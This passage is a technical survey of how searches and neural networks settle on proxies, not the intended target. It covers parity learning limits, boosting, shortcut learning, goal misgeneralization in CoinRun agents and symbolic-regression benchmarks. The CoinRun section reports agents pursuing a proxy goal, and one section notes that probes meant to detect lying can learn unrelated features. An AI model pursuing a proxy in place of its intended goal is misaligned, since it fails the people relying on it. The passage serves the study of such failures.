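| … and second smaller than third | 20 | 84.2% | 92.0% |
| … and third smaller than fourth | 5 | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| … and fourth smaller than fifth | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Each comparison between neighbours excludes some unsorted orders and never the sorted one, so the search can add the comparisons in any sequence and the score rises each time. This also holds if the search starts from the proxy "first smaller than last", and the result is an exact test with one redundant condition. The starting point matters when all 120 orders are equally likely, because "always no" then scores 99.2% and only the target scores higher. If half of the lists are sorted instead, "always no" scores 50%.

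Now suppose the target is "the number of out-of-order pairs is even", where a pair is out of order if the larger number comes first. The list 21345 has one such pair and 21354 has two. Of the 120 orders, 60 have an even number of out-of-order pairs.

Swapping any two numbers in a list changes the count from even to odd or from odd to even. A test that looks only at the first three positions gives the same answer for 12345 and 12354, because they differ only in the last two. The target gives opposite answers, so the test is right about exactly one of them. All 120 orders form 60 such pairs, so the test scores exactly 50%. The same argument works for any three or fewer positions. A search that starts with simple comparisons therefore gets a score of 50% for each comparison and for every combination that stays within three positions.

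With five numbers, a test of the relative order of four positions can reach 60%, so a long search might find a partial rule to build on. With ten numbers, the swap argument applies to every test that looks at eight positions or fewer. The difficulty also depends on the language in which the rules are written. If that language had a symbol for the number of out-of-order pairs, the search would only have to check whether that number is even.

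### What the score leaves out

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a candidate with a single wrong input in its subset scores 50%, the same as one with every input wrong. Reyzin shows that if a class contains d possible targets and no two of them have a correlation above 1/d in absolute value, a learner needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries, where τ is the tolerance of each query. Fifty inputs have 2⁵⁰ parities. With a tolerance of 0.01, which roughly corresponds to scoring each candidate on 10,000 examples, the learner needs at least about 56 billion queries.

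Yet someone who can look at individual labelled examples needs only about 52 of them, on average, to identify the hidden subset. Let cᵢ be 1 if input i belongs to the subset and 0 if not. Each example gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. With three inputs, suppose 110, 011 and 100 all have the answer 1. The equations are c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 1 and c₁ = 1, so c₂ = 0 and c₃ = 1, and the target is the parity of the first and third inputs. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can solve the equations for 50 inputs in a fraction of a second. It also works on the shuffled lists if someone writes each list as the answers to its ten pairwise comparisons.

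The method needs correct labels. If some labels are wrong at random, the equations contradict one another. Reyzin notes that most researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists for the general problem, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on variants of it. Methods that rely on averages tolerate such errors because random flips weaken every correlation by the same factor.

*Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) simulates Valiant's process on functions of 5 to 50 inputs. For parity, the score stayed flat in every setting with more than five inputs. Five inputs have only 32 parities, few enough for the search to find the target by drifting among neutral variants, and the five-input runs also failed when Fidalgo and Ye banned neutral mutations. Runs on conjunctions without "off" conditions succeeded within a generation or two, but this is weak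 evidence that the search found the exact conjunctions. A run counted as a success if its performance exceeded 0.95, and a rule that always answers "no" exceeds that threshold for any conjunction of six or more inputs.

A search can avoid these limits if it receives something other than approximate averages. Exact scores on a fixed set of visible inputs would be enough, because changing a candidate's answer on one input raises or lowers the score, which reveals that input's correct label. Reyzin lists few practical methods that go beyond averages, mainly variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing. Gradient descent, simulated annealing and most other common methods have versions that use only averages.

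A language model may also guess the exact rule from a description of the task and some sample rows, even if no partial rule has scored well. But it may stall, as usually happened when Liu and colleagues supplied only random labelled strings for their hardest expressions.

### Staircases

In a *staircase function*, the partial rules that parity lacks are part of the target. If inputs take the values +1 and −1, a product such as x₁x₂x₃ is a parity, because it is −1 when an odd number of its inputs are −1. A three-step staircase is

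f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Because the target is a number, a search can score its guesses by average squared error. Guessing zero everywhere gives an error of 3. Of the single inputs, only x₁ correlates with f, and including it reduces the error to 2. The search can then try multiplying x₁ by each remaining input. Adding x₁x₂ reduces the error to 1, and adding x₁x₂x₃ reduces it to 0. Neither x₂ nor x₂x₃ correlates with f, so the search has to begin with x₁, which would be only a proxy if the search stopped there.

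With 50 inputs and ten steps, the search tests at most 50 + 49 + … + 41 = 455 products. If the target were only the last product, the search would have to look through about 10.3 billion subsets of ten inputs, with no indication of which were close. Neural networks show a similar contrast between targets that include the earlier products and targets that are only the last one.

Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, found a general condition for targets that a learner can reach in this way on one fixed distribution of inputs. Let ψ be the current guess, with values between −1 and 1. If ψ is still far from the target f, a small set of functions that depends only on ψ must include some g whose correlation with f − ψ, the part that the guess misses, is at least γ in size. Suppose the correlation is positive (if not, use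 −g). Replacing ψ with ψ + γg changes the average squared error by at most

−2γ × γ + γ² = −γ².

If the process starts from a guess of zero everywhere, which has an error of 1 for a yes-or-no target, it takes at most 1/γ² steps, or 100 if γ is 0.1. The condition has to hold for every guess the search might reach, including any proxy. If it fails at a proxy, no small set of corrections is sure to contain an improvement.

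### Reweighting towards the proxy's errors

*Boosting* changes the data so that a proxy loses its advantage. Each round finds a rule that beats chance at least slightly, then raises the weight of the examples the rule got wrong. The final answer is a weighted vote of all the rules. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that this kind of procedure can raise a weak learner to any desired accuracy, provided that it beats chance on every distribution of inputs.

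On the half-sorted lists, "first smaller than last" scores 75.2%. Reweighting the lists so that the ones it gets wrong carry half the total weight would lower its score to 50%, while "second smaller than third" would score 67.0%. Choosing a different comparison in the next round can then improve the score.

For sortedness, some rule beats chance however the lists are weighted. Suppose each of the four comparisons between neighbours gets one vote and "always no" gets three. A sorted list then gets four votes for yes and three for no, and every other list gets at least four for no. At least four of the seven votes are correct on each list, so under any weighting at least one of the five rules must be right at least 4/7 of the time, or 57.1%. If the rule chosen in each round beats 50% by at least γ, a standard bound puts the error after T rounds at no more than exp(−2γ²T). Here that guarantees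 exact recovery within 537 rounds, because by then the bound is below the weight of a single unsorted order.

The guarantee no longer holds if the weak learner beats chance only on the original distribution. Reyzin's example is the target "the first input is on, or a hidden parity is odd", with all inputs equally likely. "Always yes" is right 75% of the time. As boosting alternates between "always yes" and "the first input is on", the share of weight on cases where the first input is off rises from a half to two thirds, then four fifths, then six sevenths. In those cases the target is the hidden parity, on which the weak learner does no better than chance, so the vote never exceeds 75% accuracy.

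Reweighting also needs information that a score alone may not provide. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2018) proved that if the score is plain agreement, no evolutionary process of Valiant's kind can reach high accuracy on every distribution for conjunctions whose length grows with the number of inputs. Weak learning from correlations is still possible for these conjunctions. The result contradicts *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009), which claimed to have proved that boosting works with correlational queries alone. That would make conjunctions evolvable on every distribution.

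Yu and Zhou's proof appears to go wrong in how it estimates a rule's score on reweighted data. The estimate requires averages that involve only the inputs, which a correlational query cannot supply directly when the distribution is unknown. Yu and Zhou used the current vote in place of the target in the query. The resulting error can be as large as the vote's error rate, which may be far larger than the advantage of the next weak rule.

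Changing the score can supply the missing averages. If a candidate gives graded answers φ between −1 and 1, its squared error is

(f − φ)² = 1 − 2fφ + φ²,

and the last term depends only on the inputs. Feldman proved that with this score evolution can reach any rule that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, as long as the sum never comes too close to the threshold. The result holds for every distribution and covers conjunctions. Each mutation adds or subtracts a small multiple of one input, and until the error is small, at least one such change reduces it. Parity remains out of reach, because even general statistical queries are not enough to learn it.

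### Deceptive scores

A small penalty per feature can make a step that would have left the score unchanged lower it instead. If each feature in the XOR example lowers the score by one point, the proxy z scores 74, z with x₁ scores 73, all three features score 97, and the exact pair scores 98. Without the penalty, a search that accepts neutral changes could add x₁ to z and then swap z for x₂. With the penalty, adding x₁ lowers the score, so a search that accepts only improvements stays at 74.

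Researchers in genetic programming call a score *deceptive* when the changes it rewards lead away from the best program. This problem arises whenever a program needs several new instructions that are useful only together. Each one alone makes the program longer or breaks something that worked, so selection removes it before the others appear. A larger population helps only if some of these low-scoring programs survive long enough to be combined.

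*Novelty search*, introduced by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, keeps such candidates by ignoring the score when it chooses parents. It describes each candidate by its behaviour, for example its answers on the validation inputs, and favours candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. The score must still be checked to detect a solution. In the XOR example, any two of x₁, x₂ and z give different answers on half of the inputs, so all three can survive even though x₁ and x₂ each score only 50%. The search can then combine x₁ and x₂ in a single step.

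Novelty search works best when there are few distinct behaviours, or when unusual ones tend to be useful building blocks. With 50 input bits, any two of the 2⁵⁰ parities differ on exactly half of the input strings, so every untried parity is equally novel and novelty search can only try them one by one.

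## Experiments with planted features in neural networks

Training changes a neural network gradually, so the network can rely on a proxy at first and switch to the target later. To find out when this happens, researchers plant a core feature (the target) and a spurious feature (the proxy) in the same inputs. They then test which one the network follows on inputs where the two predict different outputs.

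### Two Boolean features

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) used inputs whose values are each +1 or −1. One group of positions determines the core feature, a separate group determines the spurious feature, and the rest are irrelevant. The label always equals the core feature. The spurious feature agrees with it on a share λ of the examples, so its disagreement rate is 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5 the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label, and at λ = 0.9 a network that used only the spurious feature would be right 90% of the time.

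In each experiment, both features were parities or both were staircase functions, which the researchers converted into yes-or-no features. A feature's complexity depends on how many positions it uses. A typical experiment paired a spurious parity of 4 positions with a core parity of 10. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of positions for a parity, but only polynomially for a staircase.

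The main measure, *core correlation*, compares the network's answers with the core feature on balanced inputs, where λ is 0.5. It is 1 if they always match and 0 if the network only guesses. A second measure, *decoded correlation*, shows what the network has learned but may not be using. The researchers compute it by refitting the network's last layer on balanced inputs to predict one of the two features, while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

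Most of the experiments used a network with 100 hidden units and fresh examples at every step. Qiu and colleagues measured how long the network took to reach a core correlation of 0.95, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially. Training time changed little as λ rose to about 0.8, then increased sharply. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

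With a fixed set of examples, the delay often became a permanent loss of accuracy. Many runs on 20,000 parity examples ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. A harder staircase task used 60,000 examples, with 10 steps in the spurious feature and 14 in the core feature. Networks trained at λ = 0.5 reached a core correlation of 0.76 (88% accuracy on balanced inputs), while those trained at λ = 0.9 reached 0.56 (78%). One likely reason is that a network can memorise a fixed set of counterexamples instead of learning the rule behind them.

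### Gradient starvation

The delay occurs because cross-entropy, the usual training score, gives little weight to examples that the network already gets right. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the example's pull on the weights is proportional to 1 − p. Once a proxy has raised p from 0.5, where the network is undecided, to 0.99, the pull is one fiftieth of what it was, and the example contributes little to learning anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

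*Gradient Starvation* (2020) showed that a network can ignore a useful feature when another feature is enough to separate the data. The experiment used two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the groups. The horizontal coordinate alone could now separate them, and the network ignored the vertical one, although this put the boundary very close to the points. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but penalising large outputs did. The penalty limits how confident the network can become from one feature, so this result supports the explanation that such confidence stops the network from learning others.

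For the Boolean data, Qiu and colleagues calculated how much of the signal remains. Suppose the network has learned only the spurious feature and gives its answer the best probability, λ. The examples on which the two features agree are a share λ of the data, and each has a pull of 1 − λ. The counterexamples are a share 1 − λ, and each has a pull of λ. The total is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 when there is no spurious correlation, so the signal for the core feature shrinks by a factor of

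4λ(1 − λ).

| λ | Disagreement rate | Remaining signal for the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The agreeing examples and the counterexamples now have the same total pull, λ(1 − λ) each, so training continues as if half of the data were counterexamples, much as if boosting had reweighted the examples. The spurious feature can't reduce the error any further but the core feature can, which explains why the network still learned the core feature at λ = 0.99, given enough fresh data. The calculation assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. Qiu and colleagues saw this separation in their trained networks but did not prove that it must occur.

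At λ = 1 there are no counterexamples and the signal disappears. Harshay Shah and colleagues studied this case in 2020 with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and the vehicle both predicted the label perfectly. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the answers. Using larger networks, adding regularization or combining several networks did not help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same images and found that the highest-ranked features inside trained networks do respond to the photograph. A network may therefore contain information about the second feature even when that feature does not affect its answers.

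### The proxy remains after the target is learned

At high values of λ, learning the core feature did not erase the spurious one. The spurious feature's decoded correlation stayed high through long training, even with a penalty on large weights. At about λ = 0.6, it fell as the network learned the core feature.

Keeping the proxy lowers the network's cross-entropy loss. Suppose the core part of the network adds γ to the log-odds of its answer, and the spurious part adds g to the log-odds of its own. If λ = 0.9 and the core part has learned nothing, the best value of g is ln 9, or about 2.2. It falls as γ grows. Qiu and colleagues write that it would reach zero if γ became infinite, but their loss formula implies a limit of half the starting value, about 1.1. Once γ is larger than g, the proxy no longer decides the answer, though it still can on an unfamiliar input for which the core part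 gives only a weak signal. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduces the network's reliance on the proxy.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than a simple formula. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* uses *predictivity* for how reliably a feature indicates the label and *availability* for how easily a network can extract it. The researchers built each input from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, whose signs each tended to match the label. The core feature's sign matched the label 90% of the time, a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's predictivity was usually lower. They spread each number across 100 input values and added the two patterns together. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor, or made the core feature harder to extract by passing it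 through extra layers of a random network.

Because the two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies somewhat on the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured *shortcut bias*, a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature produced a clear bias, which grew as they added layers.

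The accompanying theory describes the trade-off for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In a standard nonlinear network, the feature with the larger product aμ has more influence, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. Because the derivation relies on several approximations, the exact threshold matters less than the finding that a modest advantage in availability can outweigh a difference in predictivity.

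Size has a similar effect in images. The researchers made pictures in which the colour of a circle was the shortcut and the colour of a square was the core feature. A standard image network relied more on the circle's colour when the circle had four times the square's area, even if the circle's colour was less predictive. They also tested networks on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The networks used the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking it or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds shown against the wrong background.

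### An agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it collects more reward. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right brought as much reward as going to the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

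Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In a later version of the experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and a larger share of these counterexamples helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

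In another game, a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the location as a proxy until that region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a similar game in which the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of the levels. Agents trained on a random sample of levels still learned the proxy. Agents learned the true goal when the training method favoured levels with high *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method trains it on more of those levels.

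A search can also settle on a proxy because the proxy gives more frequent feedback. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

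The CoinRun agent had learned two different proxies, one in its critic, which estimates future reward, and one in its actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor's proxy had been reaching the wall, the agent would have stopped there, but it ran straight through in all 114 cases.

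### Why shortcuts come first

The main experiments above date from 2018 to 2024. Theoretical work published in 2026 adds conditions under which a shortcut dominates, though the results differ on how long it does so.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved for very wide networks that the spurious feature is learned faster at first if

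βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀,

where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If they agree 75% of the time, the spurious feature has to be more than twice as strong as the core feature. At 95%, a strength about 1.11 times as great is enough. During this early period, the network does worse on counterexamples than if it gave both labels equal probability. Qiu and colleagues had found the same factor in the initial signal for parities, and suggested it as one reason why λ mattered so little below 0.8.

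The way engineers feed in the data can also affect which feature a network favours. In experiments on Colored MNIST, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* found that networks learned the colour quickly and the digit only later. Random noise in the images increased the bias towards colour, while smaller batches (the groups of examples used for each weight update) reduced it. The paper's theory predicts that training on all the examples at once favours the shortcut and that small random batches favour the core feature, but it assumes that the network already has a separate part for each.

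*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer that has to learn XOR, the core feature, while a simpler spurious feature also correlates with the label. The spurious feature competes with XOR and eventually suppresses it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network only learns the core feature more slowly, and it suggests that the assumption of two independent parts matters.

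*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) uses the minimum description length principle to explain why networks switch from simple shortcuts to complex features as training data grows. On partly artificial data, the networks adopted features in the same order as an ideal compressor. The account also implies that more data can do harm when the complex feature is unreliable outside the training data, since a smaller dataset may keep the network from learning that feature.

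### Feature strength in text

Language models show the same competition between features. If a model has to separate Spanish code from English prose, the language and the presence of code predict the label equally well. After further training on this task, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B sorted Spanish prose and English code by language.

Measurements on 663 pairs drawn from 37 such features suggest that each feature has a *strength*, a single number like a chess rating. The difference between two ratings predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs that were not used to fit the ratings. The language of a passage was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn some other difference between its honest and dishonest examples. These figures are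 tentative because AI tools did most of the coding and the checks on it were limited.

The reason is clearest for a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Suppose one feature shifts the average activity by a vector a and the other by b. A probe trained on passages that have both features or neither points roughly along a + b. Its scores for a passage with only the first feature and a passage with only the second then differ by

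(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²,

so the probe follows whichever feature shifts the activity further. This accounts less well for models whose own weights change in training.

The counterexamples are of two kinds, English code and Spanish prose, and a model that learns from one kind may still get the other wrong. Adding one kind to the training data, labeled according to the weaker feature, corrected the answers on the other kind in 69% of cases. This method regularly failed when the proxy was much stronger than the intended feature.

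### How planted features differ from natural ones

Planted features are cleaner than most features in real data. In the Boolean data, the two features use separate positions, and an exact rule determines every label. Qiu and colleagues point out that common text collections have neither property. Negative words may be a spurious cue in a collection of sentences or comments, but removing one can change the meaning that determines the label. Some labels are also ambiguous even to people.

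The Boolean experiments also started from random weights, whereas engineers often start from a network already trained on a large collection of images or text. When Qiu and colleagues joined digits to photographs of vehicles, pretrained networks were much less sensitive to the digits, even at high values of λ. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights never learned to recognise the birds. Engineers therefore can't use the delays measured on Boolean inputs to predict how long a particular network will take to stop relying on a proxy.

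## Searches for equations, rules and circuits with a known answer

Researchers have to probe a neural network to find out which feature it follows, but when a search returns a formula, a written rule or a circuit, they can read it and compare it with the known answer. They can then measure separately how well the results predict and how often they are the right rule, and the second figure is usually much lower.

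### How a wrong equation can fit

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that relates measured quantities, whereas ordinary regression only fits the constants in a formula chosen in advance. Many methods treat a formula as a tree, with operations such as addition and sine at the branching points, and variables and constants at the tips. The search changes the tree, a numerical routine fits the constants to the data, and the remaining error determines the score. A common measure of error, the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), is the average squared error divided by the variance of the quantity being predicted. It is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for always guessing the average.

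Suppose the true law is y = sin x and the data cover x from −1 to 1. The formula

y = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120

stays within 0.024% of the law over that whole range, so a little measurement noise would hide the difference. At x = 3 the formula gives 0.525 and the law gives 0.141. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reports predictive accuracy and symbolic equivalence separately because a wrong expression can fit well over a narrow range. *ECSEL* (2026) describes a method that fits sums of power terms. As the degree of the true polynomial rose, the method often missed the form despite a near-perfect fit, because the coefficients of its terms compensated for one another.

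More data from a wider range would reveal the errors in the polynomial above, but the search must also be able to move from it to a different formula. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that searches guided mainly by fitting error tend to get stuck on formulas that have the wrong structure but a deceptively low error, and that small changes don't improve.

### A benchmark designed to prevent recall

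A standard set of test problems is 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. These equations appear many times in language models' training data, and the models can often write them down from the variable names. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-SRBench* that when a small model repeatedly guessed at Feynman equations, its error fell sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests it was recalling the equations rather than gradually searching for them.

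Their benchmark has 239 problems in two parts. For the 111 problems of LSR-Transform, they took Feynman equations and solved them for a different variable, much as one can turn E = ½mv² into m = 2E/v². They dropped any problem that a language model could solve without seeing the data. The 128 problems of LSR-Synth combine familiar terms from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science with invented ones. In an equation for how fast a chemical's concentration A changes, −kA² is a familiar term and kA²/(1 + βA⁴) is an invented one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed the terms and judged whether each resulting equation was new. A numerical solver checked that the equation had a solution, and two experts reviewed whether it was plausible.

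One formula can be written in many ways, so Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each answer was equivalent to the true equation once the constants were removed. Its results matched those of two human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. Without the constants, the check measures only whether a search found the right form, which is a weaker standard than exact recovery.

The two strongest methods were LLM-SR and LaSR. In LLM-SR, a language model writes formulas as short programs and improves on the best ones. LaSR combines evolutionary search with ideas that a language model extracts from successful formulas. The table gives their results with the same small model, GPT-4o-mini.

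| Problems | Method | Right form | Within 10% at every test point | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | LLM-SR | 31.5% | 39.6% | 0.0091 |
| LSR-Transform | LaSR | 6.3% | 50.5% | 0.0011 |
| LSR-Synth, materials science | LLM-SR | 20.2% | 88.3% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| LSR-Synth, materials science | LaSR | 28.1% | 72.0% | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| LSR-Synth, chemistry | LLM-SR | 11.1% | 52.8% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
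| LSR-Synth, chemistry | LaSR | 2.8% | 38.9% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

On LSR-Transform and in materials science, the one of the two methods that fitted the data better found the right form of the equation less often. Someone who chose the method with the lower error would have picked the worse one for finding laws.

Shojaee and colleagues give 31.5% and 28.1% as the best recovery rates on the two parts of the benchmark, but the 28.1%, for LSR-Synth, covers only materials science. When all four fields are weighted by their number of problems, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini has a recovery rate of about 13.5% on LSR-Synth. Its formulas came within 10% of the correct value at every test point on about half of the problems.

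The benchmark also tests LSR-Synth formulas outside the range of the training data. Shojaee and colleagues found that the combinations of method and language model that found the right form more often also predicted much better out of range. This supports using such tests and suggests that GPT-4o's verdicts are informative. But the correlation is between averages for whole methods, and a single formula can pass an out-of-range test without being the true law.

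### Results from 2026

Several later studies used a version of LSR-Synth with 129 problems and a criterion from SR-Scientist, a system in which a language model analyses the data by running code. Under this criterion, a formula has the right form if some choice of its adjustable constants makes it equal to the true equation. A formula with extra terms can still count, because their coefficients can be set to zero.

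In *RISR*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes corrections to a formula based on how its remaining errors vary across the inputs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged ten times whether each final formula had the right form. It answered yes all ten times for 17 formulas and no all ten times for the other 112, so the recovery rate was 13.2%. In the same run, 82 formulas came within 1% of the truth on at least 95% of the ordinary test points, and 71 did so out of range. At least 65 formulas therefore fitted that closely without having the right form, and at least 54 did so out of range.

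| System | Within 1% on at least 95% of test points | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| PySR (evolutionary search, no language model) | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| RISR | 63.6% | 13.2% |
| Fixed list of terms (no language model) | 77.7% | 19.8% |

The figures for the first three systems are the best published ones, and SR-Scientist's two figures come from different language models. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports 10.3% to 12.7%, depending on the language model, for a system that improves its own search procedure. Judges and rules differ between studies, so a gap of a few points is little evidence that one system is better than another.

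The simplest method gives the best result in the table. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote a fixed list of common terms, such as powers, sines, exponentials and products of two variables. The list has 10 terms for a problem with one variable and 60 for a problem with three. Their program starts with each variable on its own, then performs forward selection for up to five rounds, refitting all the constants each time. It receives no description of the problem.

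For 39.5% of the problems, this program's formula had an NMSE below 10⁻⁸ both inside and outside the training range. That is twice the share judged to have the right form, so on at least a fifth of the problems the formula matched the law almost exactly on all the test data but was not judged equivalent to it. Some of these formulas may differ from the law only in their domain. The list uses √|v| where an equation might have √v, and the judges had to require equivalence over the full domain. The two expressions agree wherever v is positive, so whether such a formula is a proxy depends on which inputs matter.

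Peng and colleagues report a much higher rate, but on twelve problems chosen from LSR-Synth. They selected equations of medium complexity in which every term mattered to the fit. Their system, AgenticEvolve, recovered six of the twelve equations exactly and five more with negligible extra terms. On the same problems, SR-Scientist recovered six in all, LLM-SR three and PySR one. Each method had one run per problem. The results suggest that the low rates on the whole benchmark do not reflect a fixed limit on such searches, but they do not show how AgenticEvolve would do on the other 117 problems.

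### A formula that fits but is not the law

One chemistry problem in LSR-Synth concerns the rate at which a concentration A changes with time t:

dA/dt = −kA² − kAe^(−k₁t) + k₂A²/(1 + qA⁴).

RISR's first formula had an NMSE of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ on ordinary test data. Outside the training range its NMSE was 2.09, about twice as bad as always guessing the average. The system then added four corrections, which it kept because each lowered the error on the training data. Apart from fitted scales and shifts, they were

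- tanh(A)/(1 + t²)
- log(1 + A²)/(1 + t²)
- sin(A)/(1 + t²)
- sin(t)/(1 + A²).

The final formula was within 0.1% of the truth at every out-of-range test point. Its NMSE there was 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300,000 times lower than before, while its error on ordinary test data had fallen by a factor of less than four. GPT-6 Astra judged the formula ten times and concluded each time that it could not represent the law. The law contains an exponential decay, which the corrections approximate with other functions. One of these functions oscillates with time and nothing in the law does, so the formula and the law should diverge over a long enough time. The test range was too short to show this.

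### When the right equation scores badly

A search can also propose the law and then discard it. In a biology problem, a population P grows at the rate

dP/dt = P(a + bP + c sin ωt).

Fitting a, b and c is a routine calculation with one best answer if ω is known. When ω must be fitted too, the fitting routine that Peng and colleagues used moves from its standard starting point to a wrong frequency and stops. Every method that submitted the equation in this form got an NMSE between 0.93 and 0.97, hardly better than guessing the average, so a search that relied on this score would treat the correct form as useless.

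AgenticEvolve avoided the problem by trying many frequencies, fitting the other constants at each one, and writing the best frequency into the formula as a fixed number. LLM-SR happened to write the equation with an extra phase inside the sine, and the same fitting routine then succeeded. *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (2026) treats poor fitting of constants as a general weakness of symbolic regression. In such cases the target equation would get the highest possible score if its constants were fitted correctly, but the search scores it with poorly fitted constants.

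SR-Scientist also found the population equation, but its final answer replaced t with t − sin(κ(t − 1))/κ, where κ is about 532. This term corrects for rounding in the stored time values. It lowered the out-of-range NMSE from 1.7 × 10⁻¹² to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the law scored better with a correction specific to the data file than it did alone. Peng and colleagues counted the term as negligible. Similarly, on five problems AgenticEvolve had an exact equation among its candidates, but the selection procedure chose a version with tiny extra terms.

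In the three materials-science problems, the data could not identify the full law, because the two inputs, strain ε and temperature T, always satisfied T = 273 + 500ε, even in the out-of-range test. A formula that uses strain alone can therefore make the same predictions as one that uses both. Peng and colleagues judged the answers against a simplified law for this one path. On one of the three problems, no method found even the simplified law, because the factor needed to identify it varies by only 1.2% along the path. AgenticEvolve's formula for that problem had the wrong structure but an out-of-range NMSE of 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Detecting the error would require measurements in which strain and temperature vary separately.

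### What the language model adds

A new equation can consist of familiar parts. To test how much a language model's scientific knowledge contributes, Yao and colleagues changed only the list of terms available to their program. In one condition, a language model proposed the terms from the variable names and a description of the field. In another, it received neutral names such as x₁ and no description, but still had numerical facts about the data.

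| Source of terms | Within 1% on at least 95% of test points | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, real names | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, neutral names | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Full fixed list | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Full fixed list plus language model, real names | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Powers and products plus language model, real names | 58.1% | 10.1% |

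Hiding the names cut the language model's own recovery rate by two thirds but lowered its fitting accuracy by less than a fifth. Prior knowledge evidently helped it more with guessing the form than with finding something that fits. The language model's terms made almost no difference when the program already had the full list, but they helped a great deal when the list lacked exponentials, sines and other functions that the equations needed.

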